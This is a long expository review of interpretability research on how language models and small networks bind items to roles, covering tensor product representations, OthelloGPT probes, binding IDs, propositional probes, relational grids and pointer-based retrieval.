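To check this reasoning, the researchers built two encoders whose encoding schemes they knew. One formed explicit tensor products, and the other assigned each pair an unrelated random vector. They left both encoders untrained, so that training could not introduce any regularity, and trained a decoder to copy lists from each. Both systems copied almost perfectly. DISCOVER fitted both well when the test lists contained only familiar pairs, which confirms that a good fit on such lists proves little about reusable parts. When the lists contained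 unfamiliar pairs, it still fitted the tensor-product encoder but failed completely on the other.

On trained networks the formula needed some help. With long filler and role vectors it can drift toward the solution that memorizes each pair, and with short ones it cannot capture the network's vectors. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the squared error:

loss = squared error + λ‖F‖₂,₁ + λ‖R‖₂,₁

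F is a table of all the filler vectors, and R is a table of all the role vectors. For each coordinate in a table, the penalty squares the values across the vectors, sums the squares and takes the square root. It then adds up the results for all the coordinates. This favors solutions where whole coordinates are zero, so the vectors effectively use fewer coordinates. The researchers chose λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, using one group of withheld pairs and tested the formula on another.

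In trials on three language models with five unfamiliar pairs, the penalty raised accuracy for the period vectors from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90 at the best λ. The vectors therefore had a regular structure that the fit without the penalty had missed. This also means that a fit without the penalty can reproduce familiar sentences well from these vectors without finding reusable parts.

The formula clearly beat the baseline in nearly every case. It did so for eleven of the twelve combinations of small network and task, though some results varied widely between copies. It also did so for the period vectors of all seven language models, except at the first layer in some cases. The formula clearly beat the baseline in five of the six tasks for GPT-OSS. The researchers used rigid sentence patterns in these tests so that withholding a noun from the subject position also withheld it from the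 corresponding place in the string. Otherwise, a similar position elsewhere might have given the formula information about the missing pair.

The two exceptions were the standard transformer that interleaved letters, among the small networks, and arithmetic in GPT-OSS. While choosing λ for arithmetic, the researchers found an accuracy of 0.08 with two unfamiliar pairs and no penalty, and 0.43 with the best penalty, still below the baseline of 0.5. In the same trials, the syllogisms reached 0.94 and the code and language tasks reached 1.00. Arithmetic was an especially hard test because the researchers withheld three of the ten digits from each position, compared with 20 of 300 nouns from a position in the noun lists. The fit may have had too few examples to learn from. But the model could also represent each pair of digit and position separately, since ten digits in three positions make only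 thirty pairs. The successful edits in arithmetic don't show whether the model does this or uses tensor products, because they would work in both cases.

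## The claim that linear directions are pieces of tensor products

In many studies of language models, researchers look for a concept and find a single direction in the activations that tracks it, which seems to require no tensor products. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists such directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude of places, political outlook and the Golden Gate Bridge. By its count, 612 papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The survey also lists exceptions, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle and so take two dimensions.

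Two papers from 2026 suggest that such directions may be parts of a product code. The transformed product for Ann in the taller role is a single vector, so a researcher who tests only for "Ann is the taller one" will find one direction and no sign of its two parts. The shared parts can be seen only by examining many directions together. One paper does this for a board game and the other for simple English sentences.

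### A probe with shared parts

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips any line of enemy discs that it traps. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on 20 million games, each given only as a list of moves, yet its activations encode the state of the board. Lee, Canby and colleagues recount that linear probes trained to tell black discs from white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99%.

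Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, start from the successful probes. Each square is in one of three states, which they call colors: empty, current player's or opponent's. Separate linear probes need one direction for every pair of square and color, which makes 192 directions. OthelloGPT's activations have 512 numbers, so the probes contain 98,304 numbers in total. These separate directions don't specify that D3 and D4 are neighbors, or that "opponent's" means the same thing on both squares.

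Their alternative treats squares as roles and colors as fillers. It learns a vector r of 52 numbers for each square, a vector f of two numbers for each color, and a linear map M. The map turns an activation h into a grid B of 52 by 2, which they call the binding matrix. The score for color c on square s is

score(s, c) = r(s) · B f(c), with B = M(h)

and the probe picks the color with the highest score. Only B changes from one position in the game to the next. This probe also reaches 99%, with 64 × 52 numbers for the squares, 3 × 2 for the colors and 52 × 2 × 512 for the map, 56,582 in total.

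That is 58% of the original number, but most of the saving comes from removing a redundancy rather than from sharing parts. The probabilities for a square depend only on the differences between its three scores, so two directions per square are enough. Separate probes with two directions per square would need 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 numbers, and the tensor product uses about 14% fewer.

### Rewriting the old probes and compressing them

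The scores are linear in h, so the new probe contains an ordinary probe for every pair of square and color. With M written as a matrix, its direction is

w(s, c) = Mᵀ(r(s) ⊗ f(c))

Lee and colleagues computed these directions and compared them with linear probes they had trained independently. The two sets agreed almost perfectly when the square vectors had 64 numbers, and agreement was still high when they had 56.

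The first result is close to a rewriting of the old probes. With 64 numbers, every square can have its own coordinate. The grid B then has a separate row for each square, and M can store any two directions for that square. Any 64 three-way probes would fit this form, including probes with nothing in common. With fewer than 64 numbers, the square vectors can't all be independent, so squares have to share coordinates. The compressed probe therefore can't reproduce an arbitrary set of directions, which makes its success stronger evidence than the first result.

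Even so, any accurate linear probe would have to use much the same directions. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained probes on the model's activations, removed the directions that the probes used for each square, and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance. The linear information about a square is apparently confined to the directions they removed.

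The 192 directions might also be easy to compress for a reason unrelated to tensor products. To check, Lee and colleagues compressed the ordinary probes with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard technique that keeps the few directions that best approximate the whole set. The compressed probes were right only 85% of the time when they used as many numbers as the tensor product probe, and they needed about 50% more numbers to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favors the tensor product probe, because it was trained for accuracy, while the decomposition only approximated probes that were already trained.

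A second control is more damaging to the accuracy figure. Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's activations with a code that gave each square-color pair its own random vector and summed the 64 vectors for a board. In this code, the vectors for pairs with the same square or color have no part in common, yet a tensor product probe trained on it was also 99% accurate.

OthelloGPT differed from the controls in how its square vectors were arranged. Lee and colleagues measured, across all 2,016 pairs of squares, how well the row and column distances between two squares predicted the similarity of their vectors. These distances explained 54% of the variation in similarity for OthelloGPT, 24% for the random code and 3% for another control, whose boards had randomly colored squares. About 60% of the nearest neighbors among OthelloGPT's square vectors were also neighbors on the board. The relationships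 between the model's codes for different squares therefore reflect the board, which 192 separate probes would not have shown.

The exact angles mean less, because stretching or turning the color vectors doesn't alter any score if M is changed to compensate. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained the same kind of probe again and got 99.20% accuracy, against 99.37% for linear probes. The angle between the color vectors moved from 131.3° to 104.5° between training runs, with no change in accuracy. The square vectors have the same freedom, but so did those in the controls, so the difference between 54% and 24% is hard to explain by this freedom alone.

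### Reading a direction and writing one

Lee and colleagues then edited the board inside the model. They chose a disc, flipped it or removed it, and worked out which moves would be legal on the new board. The edit to the binding matrix swaps one product for another:

ΔB = r(s) ⊗ (f(new) − f(old))

They converted this change into a change in the activation using the pseudo-inverse of M, which is the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none. They then added the result to the activation at the latest move in every layer. On 1,000 boards, OthelloGPT's predicted moves then matched the legal moves of the edited board with almost no errors, even after several edits at once. The researchers tried a range of edit strengths for each board, which makes success easier.

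Edits with the ordinary probes worked about as well. The experiment therefore shows that OthelloGPT uses this information about the board to choose its moves, but it gives no reason to prefer products to separate directions.

The probe reads with the transpose of M and writes with M's pseudo-inverse, so the direction that detects a disc differs from the direction that places one. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why these are different kinds of object. Suppose an invertible matrix A changes the axes of the activation space. A displacement v, the difference between two activations, becomes Av, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores. The two are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length.

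The example of Ann and Bob has the same asymmetry. The vector (1, −1) reads out the taller person, but writing a person into that role requires multiplying by the role vector, (1, 0). Writing Cal in with (1, −1) would also subtract Cal from the role of the shorter person. When the role vectors are not at right angles, a tensor product code should therefore produce the mismatch between predicting and changing behavior that Wattenberg and Viégas noted, but so would any set of overlapping directions.

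The board decoded by the probe also follows the rule for flipping discs. Cao and colleagues took 1,000 positions where one legal move flips exactly one disc and another legal move leaves that disc alone. The probe's raw score for who owned the disc differed by 13.98 points between the two moves.

Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or natively stores the board as one. Othello is also more regular than language. The board always has the same 64 roles, each has exactly one of three fillers, and the rules fix what every filler means. A language model has to handle tens of thousands of words, in sentences where a role may be missing or occur several times.

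### Deriving an analogy

Zhang and McCoy apply the argument to language models. They fit one linearly transformed TPR to each model and call the fitted formula a Tensor Product Encoder. They then use it to predict the results of four common interpretability methods. Their 29,645 sentences all have the form "the doctor will see the chef", with 77 occupations for subject and object and five verbs.

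The first method is the analogy by addition, familiar from the finding that the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ by about as much as those for "man" and "woman". Take four sentences:

- A: the doctor will see the chef
- B: the doctor will call the pilot
- C: the lawyer will call the pilot
- D: the lawyer will see the chef

If the vectors are transformed TPRs, then

A = W(doctor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object) + b

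D = W(lawyer ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object) + b

Subtracting the first from the second removes the verb, the object and the offset b:

D − A = W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject)

B and C differ in the same way, so C − B equals the same expression. Setting the two differences equal gives the analogy:

D = A − B + C

To test this, Zhang and McCoy checked whether D was the closest of all the sentence vectors to A − B + C. They then replaced C − B with the difference that the fitted formula predicts, so that they had to run the model on only one sentence instead of three. The predicted differences did as well as the real ones or better. For ModernBERT, a model that turns texts into vectors for searching, the real differences between analogous pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with one another and 0.94 with the prediction, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Noise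 in individual sentence pairs probably explains why the formula can do better than the model's own vectors.

### Deriving a probe

We can derive a probe that identifies the subject of a sentence from the same formula in three steps. Let E be the grid that holds the sum of products, written out as one long vector. The activation is then h = WE + b.

1. Undo the transformation. If W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, then W⁺(h − b) is approximately E.
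2. Unbind the role. Multiplying E by the unbinding vector for "subject" gives the filler vector of the subject. Call this operation U.
3. Compare the result with every candidate word. If the rows of a table F are the filler vectors of the 77 occupations, multiplying by F gives one score for each.

Together these steps give

scores = F U W⁺(h − b)

This has the form of a linear probe with weights F U W⁺ and offset −F U W⁺b, and it needs no separate training.

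In the height example, the transformed vector for "Ann is taller than Bob" was (4, 2, 1, 3). The earlier recipe for finding the taller person carries out the first two steps and returns (2, 1). The third step scales the vectors for Ann and Bob to length 1 and takes the dot product of each with (2, 1). Ann scores 2.24 and Bob scores 1.58, so the probe outputs Ann. For the reversed sentence, Ann scores 2.24 and Bob scores 3.16, so it outputs Bob.

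A probe for the object uses the same F and W⁺ and changes only the unbinding vector. Training a separate probe for each role, as is usual, would not reveal that the probes are related in this way. On EmbeddingGemma, another model that produces vectors for whole texts, the constructed probes were at least 99.8% accurate for all three roles, about the same as trained ones. For sentences, the constructed probes did worst on subjects in ModernBERT, with 89.6% accuracy compared with 99.3% for the trained probe.

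Some small recurrent networks are a harder case. In one that reversed lists of six numbers, a trained probe identified the first number only 58.7% of the time, and the constructed probe 57.3% of the time. Yet the network's decoder produced the right list from the fitted vectors in 99.96% of cases. Zhang and McCoy count this in favor of tensor products, because the formula captures information that linear probes miss. But the first step of their derivation works only if a linear operation can undo W, and in this network evidently none can, although a nonlinear decoder can still tell the lists apart.

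### Sparse autoencoders and patching

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers use it to find concepts without listing them in advance. In a tensor product code, the natural features are word-role pairs, such as "actor as subject". Zhang and McCoy construct a detector for each pair by undoing W, unbinding the role and scoring the result against the word. Each detector is one row of the probe above. They set negative scores to zero and rebuild the activation using the pseudo-inverse of the detectors.

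The constructed autoencoders explained 96% of the variation in the activations on average, slightly less than trained ones in most cases. Their features were also good at ranking sentences that contain a given pair above those that don't. But the researchers supplied the list of pairs, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder has to discover its features. The result shows that features of this kind can share parts, but it leaves open whether the features other researchers have found in real text do.

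Activation patching is the only one of the four methods that tests behavior. The prompts were of this kind:

- the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the
- the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the

Copying the right activation from the first prompt into the second makes the model answer "linguist" instead of "actor". According to the formula, the activations of the two prompts should differ by W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject), so one can calculate the replacement without a second run. Zhang and McCoy fitted a formula for each layer of three language models and patched every layer and token position with both the real and the calculated activations. They scored each patch by how far it moved the answer toward "linguist". The scores from real and calculated patches correlated at 0.9998 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.99999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.99991 for GPT-OSS-20B,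 and differed by less than 0.002 on average.

The match is close on a task that depends on who did what to whom, but the task is narrow. Just one noun changes, always in the same position, so the formula only has to predict the typical effect of replacing one noun with another there. A list of average differences, without any products, might predict this equally well.

The fixed sentence pattern limits all four results. The subject is always the second word and the object always the last, so what the results attribute to the subject role could equally reflect word position. The derivations also treat the formula as exact, but it explained only 64–74% of the variation in the three language models' vectors, compared with 90–94% for the text-embedding models.

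### What a tensor product adds to a sum of directions

Zhang and McCoy write the linear representation hypothesis as a sum of concept vectors, h = Σ cᵢ, and describe tensor products as a more expressive version of it. They are more expressive if the concepts are single words, because the sum then loses word order. If the concepts are pairs such as doctor-as-subject, the sum also preserves order, and the tensor product is the stricter hypothesis. It requires each pair's vector to have the form W(f ⊗ r), where f depends only on the word and r only on the role.

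As with DISCOVER, a good fit to familiar sentences can't establish this. Zhang and McCoy use filler vectors of 128 or 256 numbers for 82 words and role vectors of four numbers for three roles, which is enough to give every word-role pair its own vector.

Their best evidence comes from an additional experiment in which they removed seven nouns from subject position and seven others from object position, fitted the formula to the remaining sentences, and applied it to sentences with the removed pairs of noun and position. For the three text-embedding models, the formula explained 95% of the variation on average, compared with 97% for sentences without new pairs. These models therefore seem to build the pairs from shared parts. Zhang and McCoy ran the same kind of test on small recurrent networks, and 82% to 100% of the outputs were still correct. They did not run it on the three language models,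 for which the evidence is the test with withheld pairs by McCoy and colleagues.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on artificial sequences governed by five independent hidden factors. Representing every combination of the factors in one joint product would have taken 243 dimensions. The transformers had a strong bias toward giving each factor a separate subspace at right angles to the others, even when their activations had 480 dimensions, enough to hold the full product. This is compatible with a sum of fillers bound to roles, since role vectors at right angles also put each filler in its own subspace. But it gives us less reason to expect larger products where the things represented vary independently.

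## The view that models bind items with shared indices

A tensor product combines Ann and her role in one vector. According to a rival account, based on studies of facts given in a prompt, each item stays at its own token and the model adds the same tag to items that belong together. It then answers a question by finding the item with the matching tag. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, call this tag a binding ID. It is an abstract index that depends on which pair an item belongs to, not on what the item is.

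### From the prompt to the answer

In a simplified example, a model reads the prompt "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Which city does Bob live in?" and gives each token an activation of four numbers. The first two numbers represent the token's content, and the last two represent its index. Alice and Paris share the index (1, 0), and Bob and Rome share the index (0, 1).

| Token | Content | Index | Activation |
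|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1, 1, 0) |
| Paris | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 1, 1, 0) |
| Bob | (1, 3) | (0, 1) | (1, 3, 0, 1) |
| Rome | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 2, 0, 1) |

The model can then answer in three steps:

1. The name "Bob" in the question matches the content of the earlier "Bob", and attention copies that token's index, (0, 1), forward.
2. The last token compares this index with the index of each city. The dot product is 0 for Paris and 1 for Rome.
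3. Attention copies the content of the better match, (1, 2), and the model outputs "Rome".

No vector in this procedure represents the whole fact that Bob lives in Rome. If a researcher swaps the indices of the two cities, so that Paris has (3, 1, 0, 1) and Rome has (1, 2, 1, 0), the same steps give "Paris". Swapping the indices of Alice and Bob as well brings back "Rome".

### The evidence for binding IDs

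Feng and Steinhardt's main task is slightly harder. In the prompt, each person lives in the capital of a country, such as France for Alice and Thailand for Bob. To name Bob's city, the model also has to use the fact that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b, a 2023 model, and tested two predictions.

The first prediction, factorizability, is that the model's answers depend only on the country and its index in the activation at a country's token, and likewise for people. Suppose a second prompt begins with Carl, who lives in the capital of Italy, and a researcher copies the activation at "Italy" over the one at "France" in the first prompt. Each country is in the first pair of its prompt, so the two have the same index, and the model should now answer that Alice lives in Rome and Bob still lives in Bangkok. If the activation at "Italy" had contained Carl's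 name instead of an index, the copy would have left Alice without a country. Feng and Steinhardt kept the later activations of the text at their original values, so the change could not spread before the question. The model's answers matched the prediction for both people and countries. When the researchers replaced both members of a pair, the model matched the new person with the new country and had no clear answer for the old person.

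The second prediction, position independence, is that the model matches items by their indices, not by their places in the text. LLaMA applies a token's position inside attention instead of adding it to the activation, so the researchers could change a token's apparent position without altering its vector. They gradually swapped the positions of the two people, and the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, favoring the later country regardless of which person the question was about. The researchers treat this as a bias and subtract each country's median score before picking the highest. Their accuracy figures include this correction.

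They then tested whether the model attaches the index by simple addition:

activation of person e in pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation of country a in pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is the content vector and b is the binding ID vector. The model adds these vectors instead of multiplying them, although a tensor product with suitable vectors can reproduce such a sum. The binding ID vectors for people and countries can differ, as long as the model can tell which ones match.

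Activations don't reveal b directly, but they do reveal differences. Averaged over 500 texts, the activation at the second country minus the one at the first is approximately b_A(1) − b_A(0), because the contents cancel out. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their indices and leave their contents alone. The table gives the accuracy of the answers, judged by the original text:

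| Exchange of indices | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

An accuracy near zero means that the model assigned almost every person the other person's city. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher. Like constituent surgery, this edit tests a prediction about the exact answer the model should give.

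The model also uses the exchanged facts in further reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA-65b, the prompt adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, and asks which color one of the two people likes. The model was right 73% of the time for one person and 79% for the other. Exchanging the indices on one side lowered accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and exchanging them on both sides restored it to 71% and 77%. The low figures are roughly what one would expect if the model reasoned as well from the exchanged facts as from the original ones.

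### How general the indices are

Feng and Steinhardt ran the exchanges on LLaMA and Pythia models of various sizes. The exchanges worked better as model size increased, and only the larger models showed the mechanism.

Models also seem to use the same indices for different tasks. The researchers tested this on prompts with three people and three countries. Removing the index differences brought accuracy down to chance, and putting in differences from the original task restored it to 0.88. Differences from a task that lists all the people before all the countries gave 0.87, those from sentences about favorite foods gave 0.80, and those from sentences about colored shapes gave 0.71. Differences from short biographies, whose attributes are whole sentences, gave only 0.47, compared with 0.31 for random vectors.

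Weighted sums of binding vectors also worked as indices, even with negative weights, as long as the two indices in a prompt were far enough apart. When they were close together, the model's answers were no better than chance. The indices therefore seem to be locations in a continuous subspace rather than a fixed set of labels.

Multiple-choice questions were an exception. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13b, a related model, a prompt that assigns letters to the options "Negative" and "Positive" and then shows a film review. "Negative" had the letter C in one version and A in another. They copied activations between the versions only at the end of each option word and at the space after it, where the text is the same in both. This switched the model's answers almost completely. "Negative" was the first option in both versions, so its binding ID would have been the same. The model must therefore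 have stored the letter itself at the option word, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

Their tasks also make it easy to tell which item has which role. The model has to know which person goes with which country, but the person is always the resident. In "Ann is taller than Bob", both items are people, and an index shared by both would record that they belong together but not who is taller. The formula could represent who is taller, since the two items in a pair can have different binding vectors, but a task that pairs people with countries can't show whether models use the vectors that way.

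The researchers extended the exchanges to facts with three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.03 or less when they exchanged the indices on one side. But one of the three parts was the same in both statements, as Italy is here, so two parts were enough to find the answer.

### Order of mention as the index

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) helped clarify what the index consists of. The researchers wrote texts that describe seven objects in seven lettered boxes and end with a question about what one box contains. They collected the activations at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the activations for the boxes lined up along one direction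 in the order the text introduced the boxes. The researchers found similar directions in Llama-3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

They then moved the activation of the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one text, the boxes contain, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Without the change, the model answered "coffee" for the first box. After one to six steps, it answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". It gave "map" twice and skipped "coat", probably because each index covers a stretch of the line, so a step can stay within one stretch or jump over the next. Across 1,000 texts, each object's score was highest at about the number of steps that matched its place in the order.

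This direction seems to track the order of the boxes rather than how far into the text a token is. Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of different lengths before the first fact, which shifts every later token but keeps the boxes in the same order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

Another control used sentences that mention the objects and boxes in the same order without placing any object in a box. For instance, the coffee and Box Z might be "scattered around". The values for objects and boxes in the same position were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. The models therefore seem to number the items of each kind whether or not the text relates them. When the text pairs objects with boxes in order, equal numbers indicate which object goes with which box, but they don't by themselves indicate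 that the two are related.

### Reading propositions from activations

If related items have matching binding vectors, a researcher who can measure the match can read facts out of a model without asking it anything. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a system of this kind for Tulu-2-13b. For a text about Alice from Laos and Bob from Peru, it works as follows:

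1. Linear probes examine each token and detect names, countries, occupations and foods.
2. For each country, occupation or food, the system computes how well its activation matches that of each name, and picks the name with the best match.
3. It outputs the pair as a proposition, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

The second step needs a measure of matching. The researchers assume a matrix H for which

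b_E(j)ᵀ H b_A(k)

is high only when j = k, so that the person and the attribute come from the same pair. To find H, they take a text with two pairs and move all the binding vectors to the midpoint between the two indices. The model can then no longer tell the pairs apart, and gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5. Next, they shift the first name by a small vector x and the first country by y, and shift the second name and country by the opposite amounts. F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answers after these shifts. If x and y match, the probability rises above 0.5. H is the second derivative of F with respect to x and y:

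H ≈ ∇ₓ∇ᵧF(x, y)

This method starts from how the model responds to a change, whereas a probe trained on labeled pairs would capture only the variation in its training texts.

The researchers built the system using simple templated texts, then tested it on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. The overlap between the extracted and the true propositions came within 10% of what they got by asking the model direct questions. The extracted propositions were more accurate than the model's answers when the prompt contained misleading instructions, when the model had a backdoor, and when gender stereotypes distorted its answers. In these cases the activations contained correct bindings that the model did not use.

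The system makes almost no use of the relation. Feng and colleagues infer it from the type of attribute, because a country is always where someone lives and a food is always what someone likes. This method wouldn't work for statements about who is taller than whom, or for a text that gives both a birthplace and a current home. Feng and colleagues mention role-filler binding, citing Smolensky, as a possible next step.

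### A grid of entities and relations

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that state several relations for each entity. They propose that a model numbers both the entities and the relations in the order in which the text introduces them, and gives each attribute a pair of numbers. One of their texts is about three products and twelve countries:

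| | 1: manufactured in | 2: designed in | 3: exported to | 4: banned in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: boot** | Mexico | Jordan | Turkey | India |
| **2: radio** | Japan | Brazil | France | Canada |
| **3: chair** | Sweden | Argentina | Australia | Spain |

Here France has the address [2, 3]. All twelve attributes are countries, so the type of attribute doesn't reveal the relation.

The researchers made 1,000 texts for each of five domains: countries, cities, jobs, objects, and personal relations such as spouse and boss. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each set of facts as a short story. The researchers then took the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at the attribute words and fitted a partial least squares regression, which finds the few directions in the activations that best predict the two numbers. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When the researchers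 assigned the numbers at random, the regression found no comparable fit. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, and most of the experiments used layer 15.

The activations formed a rough grid when plotted along the two best directions, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. The regression worked almost as well with unevenly spaced numbers, such as 1, 5, 30, 100, in place of 1, 2, 3, 4. The activations therefore seem to preserve the order of the cells but not the exact distances between them.

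### Moving activations across the grid

To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions by example, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The text says that Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, and also gives their birthplaces. The model must infer from the example that the question is about where people live now.

The researchers moved the activation at "Berlin" in the text toward points spread across the plane of the grid and recorded the model's score for "Berlin" as the answer. They used 10,000 points and 50 texts, and did the same for the other attributes. An attribute's score was highest when its activation lay in its own cell and fell smoothly as the activation moved away. In some domains, a few cells were missing from the map. The scores of neighboring attributes overlapped there, which suggests that the full structure needs more than two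 dimensions.

Accuracy dropped sharply when they pushed the activations along the directions of the grid, but barely changed when they used random directions as a control. This control is fairly weak, because a few random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are unlikely to affect any particular computation. Directions that carry other information about the same words would have been a harder test.

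The steering experiments are more specific. In the table above, suppose that the question gives "boot to Turkey" as the example and asks about the radio, so the answer is France. Raising the relation number at "Turkey" from 3 to 4 should change the answer to Canada, and raising the entity number at "radio" from 2 to 3 should change it to Australia. In all five domains and both models, both kinds of edit lowered the original answer's score and raised the expected answer's. Edits to the last token, where both numbers should be present, had the same effect. These results fit a procedure in which the model takes the relation from the example and the entity from the question, then looks up the cell where they meet. The researchers report changes in scores but not how often the answer changed, so their results are hard to compare with the near-total reversals that Feng and Steinhardt found.

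### Whether the grid is merely positional

Numbers that follow the order of a text may reflect only word positions. In one test, Dai and colleagues kept the first entity's facts in their original order and shuffled those of the second and third. If a text introduces Sean's birthplace and then his home, "home" remains the second relation even when Jose's home comes before his birthplace. A regression fitted to shuffled texts predicted the numbers in the original texts with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and one fitted to the original texts also worked on the shuffled texts. The fit also held when the texts left out some relations or mentioned all the entities before returning to any of them. The relation axis therefore depends on more than word order within each entity's description.

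A second test varied the meaning of the relations. Each person was linked to four occupations by relations that fell into two groups, such as jobs the person does and jobs the person hates, with the division after the first, second or third relation. Within the grid's subspace, attributes with similar relations had more similar activations, and this grouping shifted with the division. If the activations reflected only order of mention, the pattern would have been the same every time. However, in the researchers' examples, a word such as "but" or "yet" always marks the division, so the activations may partly reflect the contrast in the text.

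The grid's location varies across domains. A regression fitted to one domain often did poorly on another. Adding a translation vector, the average difference between the activations in the two domains, improved the predictions considerably. But the researchers computed a separate vector for each cell, so the correction can carry information about the answer. They found some evidence of this: in certain cases, the translation vector alone predicted the numbers better than the unshifted activation did. On a collection of real documents, the predictions were better for texts that resembled the training texts.

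The grid also makes decoding more accurate on texts that go against stereotypes, such as those in which the CEO is female and the nurse is male. The researchers decoded the right person from Tulu-2-13b 94% of the time, compared with 83% for the propositional probes and 56% for asking the model, both of which they estimated from charts in the earlier paper. The grid is the most complete index account of relational facts so far, since it includes the relation as well as the entities. But a text with three entities and four relations needs only small index numbers, and none of the tests reverses a relation between two people.

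### How the model finds the match

In the example of Alice and Bob, attention compares the index from the question with the index of each city. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) likens such a step to following a pointer in a computer program. The paper studies how a model tracks what characters in a text believe about objects and their states. The model numbers the characters, objects and states in order of mention, so that Bob might be the first character and Carla the second. It then makes two copies of such a number. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token alongside the information to be retrieved, called the payload. The other, the pointer, is moved to the later token where the payload will be used. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head brings the payload to that later token. In the Alice and Bob example,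 the address is the (0, 1) at "Rome", the payload is the city's content, and the pointer is the (0, 1) that the last token receives.

With two or three facts, order of mention may be all that the pointer needs to contain. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tried up to twenty and found that it was not enough. They distinguish three kinds of retrieval:

- **Positional:** the model finds the answer by its place in the order, such as the second group.
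- **Lexical:** it finds the answer by the word it goes with, such as whatever goes with "Ann".
- **Reflexive:** it follows a pointer to the answer word itself.

Some questions require the third kind, even though it sounds circular. For example, a model might read "Tim loves tea" and then be asked who loves tea. The activation at "Tim" cannot contain a link to tea because "Tim" comes before "tea", so searching the names would not find the link. But the activation at "tea" can store a pointer to "Tim". The "tea" in the question copies that pointer, and the last token uses it to find "Tim".

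To separate the three, the researchers ran a model on two prompts and copied the activation at the last token of the second into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer:

| Prompt | Who loves what, in order | Question |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie, Tim tea | What does Tim love? |
| Second | Joe ale, Ann pie, Pete jam, Tim tea | What does Ann love? |

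If the copied activation contains "second group", the model should answer "jam", the second item in the first prompt. If it contains "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean that the copy had no effect.

With twenty groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle groups. For those groups, the model relied more on the other two mechanisms or gave an answer from a group near the right position. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer was the last item of its group, and the reflexive one when it was the first. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed this pattern, two of them in all ten tasks.

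The reflexive result could also have occurred because the copied activation contained the word "pie" itself, not a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which the first prompt doesn't mention. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. The activation therefore contains a pointer before retrieval, and that pointer needs a target in the text.

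They summarize the mixture in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centered on p, and it is wider when p is in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For Gemma-2-2b on one task, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual distribution of answers, where 1 means identical. A purely positional formula, which assigns all probability to group p, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. This comparison puts the positional formula at a disadvantage because the researchers deliberately made the three mechanisms point to different groups. In ordinary prompts they point to the same group, and in tests where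 position agreed with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer they shared.

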